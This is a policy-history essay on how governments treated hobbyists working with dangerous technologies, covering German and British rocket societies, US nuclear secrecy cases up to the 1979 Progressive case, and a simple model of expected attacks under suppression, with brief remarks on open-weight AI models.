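# How governments have treated hobbyists working with dangerous technologies, from rocket clubs to open-weight AI

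## What suppression can do, and how to tell whether it worked

Amateurs have worked on dangerous technologies for about a century. They have built rockets, collected radioactive material at home, written encryption software that intelligence agencies did not want the public to have, and edited genes in kitchens and community laboratories. Governments have variously banned, licensed, prosecuted, monitored and befriended them, but have not settled how to treat the newest group, who download artificial intelligence (AI) models and run or modify them on their own computers.

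A hobbyist scene consists of people who work on a technology outside employers and universities and share their results through clubs, magazines or websites. A solitary experimenter whom nobody knows is not part of a scene, and nobody is well placed to notice what he is doing.

Many hobbies can maim the hobbyist or hurt a few bystanders, and ordinary safety law deals with that. Catastrophic capability is a much higher bar. It means the practical ability to kill or injure people on a mass scale, or to do comparable damage. A teenager losing a finger to a home-made rocket motor is evidence that rocketry is dangerous, but not that rocket clubs could destroy a city.

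Suppression means government action to stop or shrink a hobbyist scene. One possible result is displacement, in which the activity moves to secret, foreign or less visible settings. When a scene goes quiet, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it has dissolved or moved.

### The instruments

Policy writers call these technologies dual-use, because the same knowledge and equipment serve peaceful and hostile ends. Harris, Acton and Lin, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, count individuals, as well as states and terrorist groups, among those who could do harm with biology and computing. They doubt that the threat of retaliation helps much in those two fields, since it is hard to tell who carried out an attack. That leaves governments with measures that act earlier. There are six main ones:

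- banning the activity for everyone;
- controlling the materials that the activity needs;
- controlling information about it;
- prosecuting individuals;
- licensing, so that only approved people may take part; and
- liaison, meaning contact with a scene that leaves it legal and asks members to report worrying behaviour.

Materials controls work best at a chokepoint, a scarce input or an intermediary that most users depend on, such as fissile material or a DNA supplier. They also vary in strictness. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) sets out four options for shop and online sales of chemicals that bomb-makers misuse: ban the sale, require a licence to buy, keep a registry of buyers who show identification, or leave the rules alone and add outreach, training and reporting by retailers. Under most of these options, hobbyists can carry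 on with more paperwork.

Information controls include secrecy orders, prior restraint (an order that stops publication before it happens) and export controls, which require a licence before goods, software or technical information can go abroad or to foreigners. Published information is very hard to take back, which limits what these controls can do. But much technical skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and written instructions do not convey, so a leaked document may be less useful than it looks.

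Prosecution removes one person and is meant to deter others. Evidence that it deters is thin, at least for terrorism. *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) reviewed the available research and found no statistically discernible effect of harsher punishment on aircraft hijackings, though it noted that very few studies had examined this.

Licensing can fall almost anywhere on the scale, from a safety rule that lets any careful adult get a licence to a requirement for a professional laboratory, which in effect bans amateurs. Liaison is the only instrument that depends on the scene surviving, because officials rely on members to report one another.

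### Open-weight models and fine-tuning

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. The developer sets the weights through long and expensive training on data. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, so they can refuse a customer's request, log it or close the account. Others publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run without further contact with the developer. Users can also fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on new data to change what it does, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model to summarise its own style of medical notes. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives examples of uses ranging from a customer service bot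 to an automated cyberattack. Fine-tuning can also undo the safeguards that the developer built in, and, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses, nobody can recall a model after its release.

In its November update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed models.

### A model of expected attacks

Whether suppression makes people safer depends on three quantities, and a crackdown can push them in different directions. Suppose that each person with harmful intent makes one attempt a year. Then:

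*expected attacks per year = people with harmful intent × chance that an attempt would succeed if nobody intervened × chance that nobody stops it first*

Researchers who estimate terrorism risk use similar formulas. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) multiplies the rate of attempts by the chance of success and the severity of the result, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does nearly the same. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses six terms, including one for practical obstacles such as avoiding the police. The three-part version leaves out severity, so it suits a single class of attack, in this case attacks large enough to count as catastrophes. It has a separate term for the chance of being stopped because that is the term a crackdown is most likely to worsen by accident.

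In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a scene has 10,000 members, ten of whom want to do serious harm. Each of the ten has a 1% chance of succeeding if left alone. Members know one another and talk to the authorities when somebody worries them, so 60% of attempts are stopped early. Then the government bans the activity. The scene shrinks to 3,000 people, who meet in secret and no longer report anyone, because doing so would reveal their own involvement. The chance that an attempt is stopped drops to 10%.

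| Case | People with harmful intent | Chance of success if nobody intervenes | Chance that nobody stops it | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 10 | 1% | 40% | 0.040 |
| Ban; harmful members leave in proportion | 3 | 1% | 90% | 0.027 |
| Ban; only law-abiding members leave | 10 | 1% | 90% | 0.090 |
| Materials control, no ban | 10 | 0.5% | 40% | 0.020 |

If harmful members leave at the same rate as everybody else, expected attacks fall by about a third, from 0.4 to 0.27 (0.3 × 0.9). If only law-abiding members leave, expected attacks rise to 0.9, which is 2.25 times the old level. The two cases differ only in who leaves, since the ban, the size of the remaining scene and the loss of reporting are the same in both.

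With these figures, the ban reduces expected attacks only if it makes at least six of the ten harmful members give up. If seven give up, it does so even if the police never stop anyone again (3 × 1% = 0.030). So the argument over a ban is mostly about whether dangerous people are more or less likely than harmless ones to obey it. A harmful member who quits the club but carries on in a basement or another country hasn't given up and still belongs in the count.

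The table omits a decent argument for the ban: clubs help harmful members as much as anyone else by passing on tacit knowledge, correcting beginners' mistakes and pooling equipment. If the ban also halved the chance of success by disrupting this teaching, the worst row of the table would fall from 0.090 to 0.045, close to where it started. This effect should be largest for technologies where supervised practice matters most, and smallest where the useful thing is a file that anyone can copy.

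Controlling a material lowers the chance of success for everyone who needs it, including people no club member has ever met. It does not depend on who obeys or on people informing on their friends. In the last row of the table, a materials control halves expected attacks, while the scene stays the same size and its members talk as much as before.

Real controls on materials work less well than that, mainly because people substitute other materials or methods. The National Academies committee recounts that when individual chemicals were controlled in Northern Ireland, the Provisional IRA changed its methods and did as much damage as before. The committee therefore advised against controlling one chemical at a time. But early evidence from the European Union indicated that controls on retail sales had reduced the amount of these chemicals on the market and made suspicious incidents easier to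 investigate, though they put some burden on industry and ordinary users. The committee also warned that terrorists shut out of explosives altogether could turn to knives, firearms or vehicles. That would still be a partial success in preventing catastrophic attacks, since an attacker with a knife cannot kill thousands.

The fall from 60% to 10% is made up, but there is some evidence that reporting by other people matters. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 terrorist plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. Initial clues from law enforcement or the general public exposed more than 80% of the plots that failed, and tips from the public and informants accounted for about 40%. Plots by single actors reached execution nearly twice as often as plots by groups. We would expect this if companions leak plots, although lone attackers also differ from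 groups in other ways. *Building on Clues* advised police to avoid tactics, such as religious or ideological profiling, that could damage trust with people in or near radical movements.

American mass shooters show a similar pattern. Many revealed their plans beforehand, according to *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, and the young ones told their peers more often than anyone else. None of these people were hobbyists in the relevant sense, and Strom and colleagues could only study plots that became public. Still, a policy that teaches hobbyists to keep quiet gives up a useful source of warnings.

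Righetti also points out that the terms are not independent. A person able to do very hard technical work is probably also better than average at avoiding detection. If so, the chance of stopping a harmful member who could have succeeded is lower than the 60% for a typical one, and losing the scene's tip-offs does somewhat less harm than the table implies.

### Where people go after a crackdown

Nobody has measured displacement well for a scene that worked on physically dangerous technology. Two online crackdowns come closer, because websites leave traffic records.

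Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, followed a police campaign against "booters", websites that charge a few dollars a month to flood a chosen target with internet traffic until it stops working. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 of the largest, about half of those then running. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, but they drew 80–90% fewer visitors, and the worldwide volume of attacks fell by 20–40%. The effect was gone within about six weeks. A second round of seizures in May 2023 achieved very little, and every service it hit returned. An earlier private measure had displaced customers: when the largest hacking forum closed its section for these services in 2016, they scattered across chat channels with no central meeting place.

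A cheaper approach did better for a while. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning people who looked for such services that the attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues recount that the adverts cost a few thousand pounds, and that attacks on British targets stayed flat while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect faded soon after the adverts stopped.

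Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) was fairly positive about the takedowns, saying that if booters went from being toys for teenagers to niche services for committed criminals, "that alone would be a win". This is sensible for a nuisance crime, since the damage grows with the number of users. The same reasoning doesn't apply to catastrophic capabilities, because the casual majority were never going to kill thousands of people and nearly all the risk comes from the committed few who stay.

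People who stay with a community seem to differ from those who leave. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two hostile communities that set up their own websites after the discussion site Reddit shut them out. They compared the 120 days before Reddit acted with the 120 days after. A community of Donald Trump supporters fell from 80,002 users to 38,510, and a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate fell from 18,088 to 2,270. The members who moved to the new sites had already been the more active ones. Language in the Trump community became more hostile after the move, while most changes in the other community were too small to distinguish from chance.

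So neither simple row of the table is likely to be right. Suppression can shrink a scene a great deal, and the people who remain are keener than average. Their keenness doesn't imply harmful intent, since the most committed member of a rocket club may just be the one who likes rockets most.

### Two questions, and why the answers are uncertain

The same two questions apply to every scene, from the rocket clubs to open-weight AI:

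1. Could these amateurs have caused a catastrophe?
2. Where did the people and the knowledge go afterwards?

If the hobbyists had practically no chance of success, the expected number of catastrophes was close to zero both before and after the crackdown. The government may have prevented some hand injuries and broken windows, but it cannot take credit for preventing a disaster. If the chance was real, the outcome depends on where people went. Members may have given up, joined a company or a state weapons programme, moved abroad, or continued in private. Their knowledge may have gone with them, or it may have stayed in print, in manuals that libraries still hold after the scene has disappeared.

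Answers to both questions rest on weak evidence. Few governments counted hobbyists before acting against them, and fewer counted again later, so before-and-after figures like the 10,000 and the 3,000 are usually missing. People who continue in secret try to avoid notice, and court files record only those who were caught. Hobbies also shrink for reasons unrelated to the law, such as cost, boredom or war, and there is no way to observe the same country without the ban for comparison.

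The hardest problem to get around is that catastrophes are rare with or without a ban. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic is about 0.15%, and that it might rise to 1.0% if future AI systems gave novices strong laboratory and planning help and nobody added safeguards. His range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. The chance of fifty years without such an attack is about 93% at the lower rate and still about 61% at the higher one. Fifty years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence about which rate was correct, even though the rates differ nearly sevenfold. A government that sees no disaster learns almost nothing about whether its policy worked, whether it banned the hobby or left it alone.

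Counter-terrorism as a whole also has little evidence about which measures work, despite budgets far larger than anyone has spent on hobbyists. Lum and colleagues found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven evaluated whether a measure worked with even moderate rigor. One of the clearer results was that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but the reviewers could not rule out that some attackers had switched to bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking.

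## Rocket societies in Germany and Britain, 1927 to 1964

Rocket clubs are the earliest case. German enthusiasts of the 1920s wanted to fly to the Moon. Fifteen years after they founded their main society, several of its members were building ballistic missiles for Hitler's army. British enthusiasts had the same ambition but built very little, partly because of a Victorian law on explosives.

### A club with its own launch site

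About ten people founded the Verein für Raumschiffahrt (Society for Space Travel, or VfR) on 5 July 1927 in a tavern in Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland. The local court at first objected to the name because German had no word for space travel. The society had 500 members after a year and more than 1,000 soon after September 1929, according to *Prelude to the Space Age* (Winter, 1983), a Smithsonian history of the early rocket societies. About a fifth of the early members were engineers.

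In September 1930 Rudolf Nebel, the club's secretary, persuaded the city of Berlin to lease him a disused army site in the suburb of Reinickendorf for about four dollars a year. Unemployed craftsmen lived there rent-free and worked on the rockets. By May 1932 the club had made 87 flights and more than 270 ground tests. Its best rockets climbed about 1.5 kilometres.

In October 1931 one of the group's rockets came down on a police building and broke two roof tiles. The police banned further experiments but allowed them again after three weeks, with conditions: a weight limit, ground tests before any flight, special permits for heavier rockets, and launches only in working hours on calm days. These were ordinary safety rules, and they seem to have reduced flying a good deal. They also moved some of the activity elsewhere. In 1933 the group took a heavier rocket to an island on the edge of Berlin,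 and then to a boat on a lake near Potsdam. The river police came to look and let them continue.

### The army's terms

The army became interested in rockets before it had any dealings with the club. By 1929 stunts with rocket-powered cars had made rockets famous in Germany, and Colonel Karl Becker, who ran the army's ballistics and munitions section, ordered a review of their military potential. The Versailles Treaty limited German weapons but did not mention rockets, which added to their appeal. On 17 December 1930 the army approved a rocket budget of about $50,000 a year. Becker wanted a rocket that would carry more than any existing shell and fly farther than any gun could fire. He told Captain Walter Dornberger, the officer responsible, that secrecy was "paramount".

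In the spring of 1932 Becker, Dornberger and a colleague visited the Berlin site in civilian clothes. The amateurs had no proper measurements to show them. Nebel, who needed money, had approached the army without telling the club's board. In August he demonstrated a rocket at an army range, where it rose about 30 metres, swerved and crashed in a forest. The army then offered to support the work on the condition that it took place in secret on army property, and Nebel refused.

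Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old student in the club, accepted similar terms. He started work for the army in the autumn of 1932, on 1 November by most accounts, before Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. His grant also paid for his doctorate. He later said that army money had seemed "the only practical approach to space travel".

Winter writes that the army officers wanted a possible weapon to themselves, and does not list public safety among their reasons. The police were satisfied with a permit system, even though their own roof had been hit.

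### What the Nazi state banned

The VfR was already failing when the new government turned against private rocketry. The Depression had driven away its donors, and membership fell below 300. Nebel then signed a contract with the city of Magdeburg to launch a man in a rocket to test a theory that humanity lives on the inside of a hollow Earth. The club's other leaders suspended him and tried to have him prosecuted. The club collapsed at the end of 1933, and in January 1934 its president and vice-president urged members to join another society. Nebel lost the launch site later that year over a 1,600-mark water bill.

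David Darling's online encyclopedia entry *Verein für Raumschiffahrt* gives the usual account of what followed, in which the Nazis banned all rocket experiments and all discussion of rockets outside the military. The ban on experiments is well supported. Friedrich Sander, a manufacturer, received four years in prison for "negligent treason" after he sold life-saving rockets to the Italian government. In Hanover the Gestapo summoned Albert Pullenberg, a young man who ran his own small club, and warned him about the ban, but he carried on until 1937.

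The ban on discussion is harder to establish. Winter could not find the propaganda ministry's order to newspapers. A former editor recalled that it required stories about rocket research to pass a censor first, which is prior restraint but not a total ban. The successor society published a journal on space travel and other transport from 1934 to 1937. Another society, founded in Breslau in 1937, had 400 members by the outbreak of war, and its magazine lasted until paper ran short in 1943. Krafft Ehricke, who wrote for it, thought the ban covered only military rockets.

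People in Germany could evidently write about voyages to Mars if they did not discuss hardware and were careful in dealing with foreigners. In October 1934, British Interplanetary Society leader Philip Cleator reported that somebody was opening his letters from Germany and that his correspondents had asked him not to use the word "rocket". He had also heard that the German government had offered the successor society research money on condition that it published nothing, and that the society had refused. Werner Brügel, a journalist who planned an international information bureau on rocket travel, spent two years in prison, although according to one account the reason was a book he had written.

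### Whether the crackdown helped to produce the V-2

The army moved its rocket work to Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in 1937. Winter names seven VfR members who joined the army programme, including von Braun and Nebel's closest collaborator, Klaus Riedel. Several had spent the intervening years at the electrical firm Siemens, "placed in cold storage", as one of their colleagues put it, until the army had room for them. Pullenberg followed in 1939, after Dornberger had advised him to get an engineering degree, and some of his assistants went too. Others left the country, including Willy Ley, the VfR's vice-president, who went to the United States by way of England in 1935. Nobody has traced most of the VfR's thousand or so former members.

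The result was the V-2, a missile with a range of about 320 kilometres. According to *Aerospace in Germany*, a chronology from the German aerospace centre (DLR), the army launched about 3,200 of them between September 1944 and March 1945, killing 5,000 people. Physics Today's *Von Braun*, a review of Michael Neufeld's biography, notes that the missile killed more of the slave labourers who built it than enemy civilians.

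These figures help to answer the first test question, whether the amateurs could have caused a catastrophe. A state with a large budget, thousands of forced labourers and a decade of work killed fewer than two people per missile where the missiles landed. A club whose rockets sometimes came down on neighbouring property had no catastrophic capability and no prospect of acquiring any, and there is no sign that its members wanted to hurt anyone. But the formula for expected attacks leaves out the thousands whom the V-2 killed, because it counts only people who act on their own, not what a government may do with the hobbyists it absorbs.

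The army began absorbing the club's talent before the government suppressed rocket clubs, so suppression did not cause the V-2 by driving talent into the army. The army funded its programme three years before the club collapsed, and it hired von Braun before the Nazis took power. The club's secretary had also sought a military contract. The army would probably have absorbed this talent even under a government that left rocket clubs alone.

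Without the club, the army would certainly still have tried to build missiles, since it had money, a motive and, from 1931, an industrial contractor. But Dornberger admitted that the army's early payments to individual inventors had produced no results. Neufeld told HistoryNet that von Braun "really was indispensable" because, unlike good engineers, good managers of engineers were scarce. John Lienhard of the University of Houston goes further and traces the V-2 to the spaceflight craze rather than to any military vision. That probably gives the army too little credit, since Becker knew what he wanted in 1930. Without the club, Germany would most likely have had a long-range missile later, or a worse one, or none before the war ended.

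That argument concerns the club's existence more than its suppression. Because of the ban, a German who wanted to build large rockets after 1934 could only work for the state or emigrate. The men waiting at Siemens had no private firm or university club to join instead. The army already had the man it needed most, but the lack of alternatives must have made it easier to recruit others.

The army's monopoly gave Germany little military advantage. In an interview with the National WWII Museum, Neufeld said that Germany would have done better to invest in conventional aircraft, and that missiles became a global threat only with nuclear warheads, bigger engines and better guidance. According to the New York Review of Books, the army produced too few V-2s to be militarily useful. More dangerous missiles came during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union recruited the German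 engineers.

### Britain and the Explosives Act

Cleator founded the British Interplanetary Society in Liverpool on 13 October 1933, with 15 members. The society wanted to build rockets, but the Explosives Act 1875 made it an offence to manufacture explosives without authorisation. In March 1936 Cleator wrote that the government had prohibited a member's experiment. An official reply later confirmed that such work would breach the Act, but did not explain how.

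Enforcement was patchy. In June 1934 Gerhard Zucker, a German who promoted rockets as a way to carry mail, fired two in Sussex with 2,864 letters and cards on board. Newspaper reporters watched the launches, but nobody prosecuted him. The authorities also did not interfere with Harry Grindell-Matthews, an inventor who tested rockets behind barbed wire on his estate in Wales and was apparently taking government money to develop an anti-aircraft weapon.

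Eric Burgess founded the Manchester Interplanetary Society in 1936, when he was 16. On 27 March 1937 its members tried to launch six home-made rockets on waste ground at Clayton Vale before a large crowd. Five barely left the ground. The sixth burst, and Gurbir (2012) reports in *Manchester first Rocket Scientists* that it injured three people, one of whom needed hospital treatment. The club's secretary blamed spectators for refusing to keep their distance.

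Four members received summonses under the Act. Burgess described the case in the bulletin of the British Interplanetary Society (1938). His barrister argued that Parliament had meant to control commercial factories, and that making a small quantity for an experiment was not "manufacture". The magistrate did not accept this. At the final hearing on 14 June 1937, after two adjournments, he suggested that the prosecution withdraw the summonses if Burgess promised not to use a particular chemical mixture again. He added that the law existed to protect the public and the experimenters, not to prevent experiments.

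Later accounts disagree about who won the case. Gurbir says Burgess successfully argued that the boys were doing research, not making explosives. Gatland wrote in *Rocket Propulsion* (1945) that the court had found an infringement of the Act. Burgess, who was there, said that the mixture was illegal but nobody was convicted, and that the court never decided whether a rocket of this kind counted as a firework.

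The bargain was narrower than a ban, but British rocketeers treated it as one. Winter says it ended both societies' hopes of experimenting legally. The Manchester club split in December 1937, and Burgess and another member formed a new group that kept testing in secret, at least once on the moors under cover of fog. Testing had moved rather than stopped, but the change may have made the public safer on balance, because the injuries in March had happened when a crowd stood too close, and the test on the moors had no crowd.

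Neither British club could have caused a catastrophe. Both were too poor to build much, so it is difficult to say how far the Act held them back. The national society's research fund once stood at £5. When Robert Truax, an American rocket experimenter, visited in July 1938, he thought the members lacked the money and facilities to experiment. They spent their evenings designing a Moon ship on paper.

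Britain probably lost little in the war as a result. It developed military rockets under Alwyn Crow at the Ministry of Supply, but these had a much shorter range than the V-2. The government had shown no interest in the amateurs' approach. The Air Ministry had told Cleator that it would not be justified in spending time or money on jet propulsion, and in 1940 Burgess offered the government a rocket design for use against aircraft, without success. If Neufeld is right about the V-2, a British equivalent would have been a waste of money.

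The case for a longer-term loss is stronger. Members of the American Rocket Society could run tests with only occasional trouble from the police, and they went on to found a major rocket company. Britain had fewer people with that kind of practice, though it did have some. Arthur Cleaver, who worked on the design of the unbuilt Moon ship, became one of the country's leading rocket engineers. Burgess emigrated after the war and worked in the American space industry.

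### The 1964 accident

The Allies banned rocket research in Germany after the war. In 1952 eleven enthusiasts founded what became the Hermann Oberth Society, which was committed to only peaceful uses. By the early 1960s private launches near Cuxhaven, on the North Sea coast, attracted tourists. According to an archived Wikipedia article, officials feared that mail rockets and research rockets were a cover for developing military missiles. In December 1963 a private company had demonstrated its rockets to military staff from countries outside NATO.

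Zucker was still demonstrating rockets in 1964, when one exploded in Braunlage, a resort in the Harz mountains. It killed two schoolboys, according to Flying Cars and Food Pills, a website that covers rocket mail, though other accounts report three deaths. The website also says that Zucker served six months for involuntary manslaughter and that West Germany then banned all non-governmental rocket experiments. According to the Wikipedia article, however, officials stopped the launches at Cuxhaven in June 1964 under air traffic law, and the ban was not total.

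Neither source is strong, but judging by the choice of law, the deaths were probably more an opportunity for officials to act than their main reason for acting. Zucker's rocket had exploded on the ground, so a government worried about a repeat would have used its rules on explosives. Air traffic law was better suited to stopping rockets that flew high and far, which had worried officials before the accident.

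Zucker's rockets could kill spectators but do little other harm, and the manslaughter case dealt with that danger. The sale of a working design to a foreign army was more dangerous, but the seller was a company with customers, and an export licence could have controlled the sale without restricting hobbyists. It is unclear what happened to the private launchers. The Hermann Oberth Society survived for decades. Muellerfreitag's *The German Elon of the 70s* recounts that OTRAG, a West German firm, was launching rockets from Zaire by the late 1970s, but a commercial venture more than ten years later is poor evidence that the 1964 restrictions drove anyone abroad.

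## Nuclear secrecy and outsiders who used public sources, 1946 to 1979

After 1945, outsiders interested in nuclear weapons could work only from public sources, because nobody outside a government could get the material a bomb needs. They had no hardware for police to inspect, as a rocket club did, so the United States government tried to control what they wrote. Most of them were physicists, students or journalists rather than hobbyists in the strict sense, but a hobbyist, a computer programmer who collected documents about the bomb, brought the government's main court case to an end.

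### Information that is secret from birth

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in the summer of 1946, a few months after news broke of Soviet atomic spying in North America. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. All of it was secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) released it.

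Quist's *Security Classification of Information* identifies two features of Restricted Data that no other American secrecy rule shares. Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning secret from the moment it exists, whereas an ordinary government secret becomes secret only when an official decides that it should be. The rules on Restricted Data, whose penalties included death, also apply no matter who produced the information. A private citizen working from library books can create Restricted Data without breaking any law, but he commits an offence if he passes it to someone without a clearance, and he may have no right to keep his own notes.

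It is less clear that Congress meant the law to cover private citizens. Wellerstein (2012) calls the 1946 text vague on this point in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, though a broad reading was common at the time. No court has settled the question.

A second Atomic Energy Act replaced the first in 1954. It kept the born-secret rule and added the "design" of weapons to the definition of what was secret. It also made release easier. The AEC could now publish data that posed no "undue risk", whereas the old test had ruled out any adverse effect on security. The larger change was to reactor policy. The 1946 Act had rested on the assumption that helping a country build a reactor helped it build a bomb. Under the 1954 Act, the United States offered help with reactors and relied on safeguards to stop anyone from diverting the nuclear material. For civilian nuclear power, it had moved partly from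 controlling information to controlling materials.

### Nine physicists in Philadelphia

The first outsiders to challenge nuclear secrecy were nine physicists and other scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on radar during the war. In the autumn of 1945 they held seminars on how the bomb worked, using pre-war journals and the government's published history of the project. They wanted to show that secrecy was futile, and they turned their notes into a book.

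Their publisher's reviewers were nervous, so the physicists sent the manuscript to the War Department, where a section on weapon design alarmed officials. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, advised the department to say only that the work was not its own. He saw that officials could not ask for specific cuts without revealing which of the physicists' guesses were right. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, wanted the section out anyway. One of his staff accused the physicists of having seen secret reports, since they had used a particular technical term, but William Stephens, who led the group, replied that the word was in Webster's dictionary.

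The authors gave in and cut the section. The AEC then wanted all 30 or 40 copies of the original draft, but the publisher had lost the list of who had them. By the time the book appeared in late 1948, it was stale, and hardly anyone noticed it. One of the graduate students later had to answer for his part in it at a security clearance hearing.

Wellerstein concludes from the episode that officials who try to censor something draw attention to it, and that if they fail, they confirm what had been only speculation. Bradbury's policy of saying nothing mostly prevailed for the next thirty years, partly because few people tested it.

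### The burned magazine

The AEC departed from that policy in March 1950, when it telegraphed *Scientific American* to stop publication of an article by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb. The article urged the country to reconsider its decision to build a hydrogen bomb. The AEC had seen a draft that Bethe had shown to colleagues. Part of the April issue had already been printed when the telegram arrived.

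When the editor, Gerard Piel, asked which passages it objected to, the AEC replied that any details could compromise security. It eventually settled for cutting several sentences. By Scientific American's account, an AEC agent burned 3,000 printed copies on 20 March and supervised the melting of the plates. The historian Alfred McCoy wrote in the magazine in 2020 that one of Piel's partners had suggested burning the copies because somebody might piece shredded paper back together.

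Piel feared that someone at the AEC would leak the story to Senator Joseph McCarthy and make the magazine look disloyal, so he took it to the *New York Times* himself. It ran on the front page on 1 April, which made national news of an article written for a magazine with a circulation of about 100,000. FBI agents watched Piel more closely afterwards.

The burning seems to have protected little. Physics Today's *H-Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reported Piel's claim that the deleted statements included information already in print. The article also could not have revealed a working hydrogen bomb design, because nobody had one. The idea that made the weapon practical came in early 1951.

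### Livermore's experiment with beginners

By the 1960s American officials worried about how many more countries would get the bomb. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began a secret test of how much protection secrecy gave. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible weapon design from public sources. Robert Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left in 1966. They had unclassified computing and technical support. They had no access to secret documents, but they needed security clearances because under the born-secret rule their work would be secret as soon as they wrote it down.

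The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment. Managers allowed the participants to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because committee members' facial expressions might give them hints. The experiment was planned for one year but took three, ending in April 1967.

James Frank, the weapon designer who edited the final report, told government audiences that the experiment had succeeded. A State Department notice called the design "workable", according to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling him that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

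Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is much more sceptical. Censors removed most of the technical evaluation before release. In what remains, two Livermore reviewers wrote that the participants' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted, and that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with theirs. Wellerstein finds no evidence that the design would have worked as intended. Frank's remarks to officials at the time are some evidence that it would have worked at least partly, but nobody without a clearance can check this.

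Even a complete success would be weak evidence of what amateurs could do. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and ranked these three in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. He also thought that understanding was much harder to transfer than documents, a common point about tacit knowledge. Above all, the participants did not have to build anything or find any fissile material. According to an appendix to their report, plants to produce the material would cost about $60 million, and running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year.

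In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote a term paper on bomb design from public sources to argue for tighter control of fissile material. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave it an A and took it out of circulation. Dyson thought the sketch was too rough to tell whether it would explode, but he was alarmed at how easily a 20-year-old had gathered the information. The government left Phillips alone. When someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the paper in February 1977, Phillips went to the FBI. He would have had good reason not to report the approach if he had expected charges under the Atomic Energy Act.

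### The *Progressive* case

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer and anti-nuclear campaigner, to write about weapons secrecy. Morland had an economics degree and had taken a few undergraduate science courses. Over six months he read public sources, toured weapons plants with official permission and interviewed employees, usually telling them what he was doing. He then wrote an article explaining how he thought a hydrogen bomb worked.

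On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy, which had taken over the AEC's secrecy powers, and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data. They offered to help rewrite those parts and did not object to the rest. The editors refused the offer, and the government sued on 8 March.

Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against publication the next day. At a hearing on 26 March he proposed mediation by a panel of scientists, journalists and a lawyer. When this last attempt at a settlement failed, he issued a preliminary injunction. As far as he knew, no American court had imposed this kind of prior restraint on a publication before.

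The government relied on the born-secret rule. Its lawyers argued that even public information could become secret when somebody compiled it, and that the article also contained a previously unpublished core. They identified three concepts they wanted to protect. The Secretaries of State and Defense swore that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread. Bethe, whose own article the AEC had censored in 1950, swore the same and said that Morland's material was not in the public literature. One of the magazine's expert witnesses, however, used Bethe's article as a source.

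The defence argued that the information was public and that any competent person could assemble it. One scientist, in an affidavit printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, said this required only "an unexceptional knowledge of physics". Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, was not persuaded. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and thought recognising and combining the right facts took real skill.

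Much of the press and many scientists sided with the government, or at least wanted the magazine to back down. The *Washington Post* urged the editors to remove the disputed passages. The Federation of American Scientists, whose founders had insisted in 1945 that there was "no secret to be kept", asked both sides to settle.

The government's position weakened over the summer. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, gave his side in *Wrestling with Leviathan*. He wrote that officials had to admit that two of the three concepts were already public, and said that Morland had got the third wrong. They also admitted that they had declassified scores of equally revealing documents by mistake and left them on library shelves. In June Warren refused to lift the injunction, in an opinion so secret that the defendants could not read it. The government then told the appeals court that technical information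 was not speech protected by the First Amendment, an issue that came back in later court rulings on computer code.

### Hansen's letter

Charles Hansen, the document collector, was a 32-year-old programmer from Mountain View, California. During the case he ran a contest to design a hydrogen bomb. The winner would be the first entrant whose design the Department of Energy classified. In late August 1979 he wrote an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to newspapers. About half of the letter described how he thought the weapon worked and how it had been developed. The rest criticized the government's conduct, including its failure to act on leaks that he blamed on prominent government scientists.

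The appeals court heard the *Progressive* case on 13 September. On 15 September the government obtained an order to stop the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, from printing Hansen's letter. The next day the *Press Connection*, a small newspaper in Madison, printed it in full. On 17 September the Justice Department announced that it was dropping both cases.

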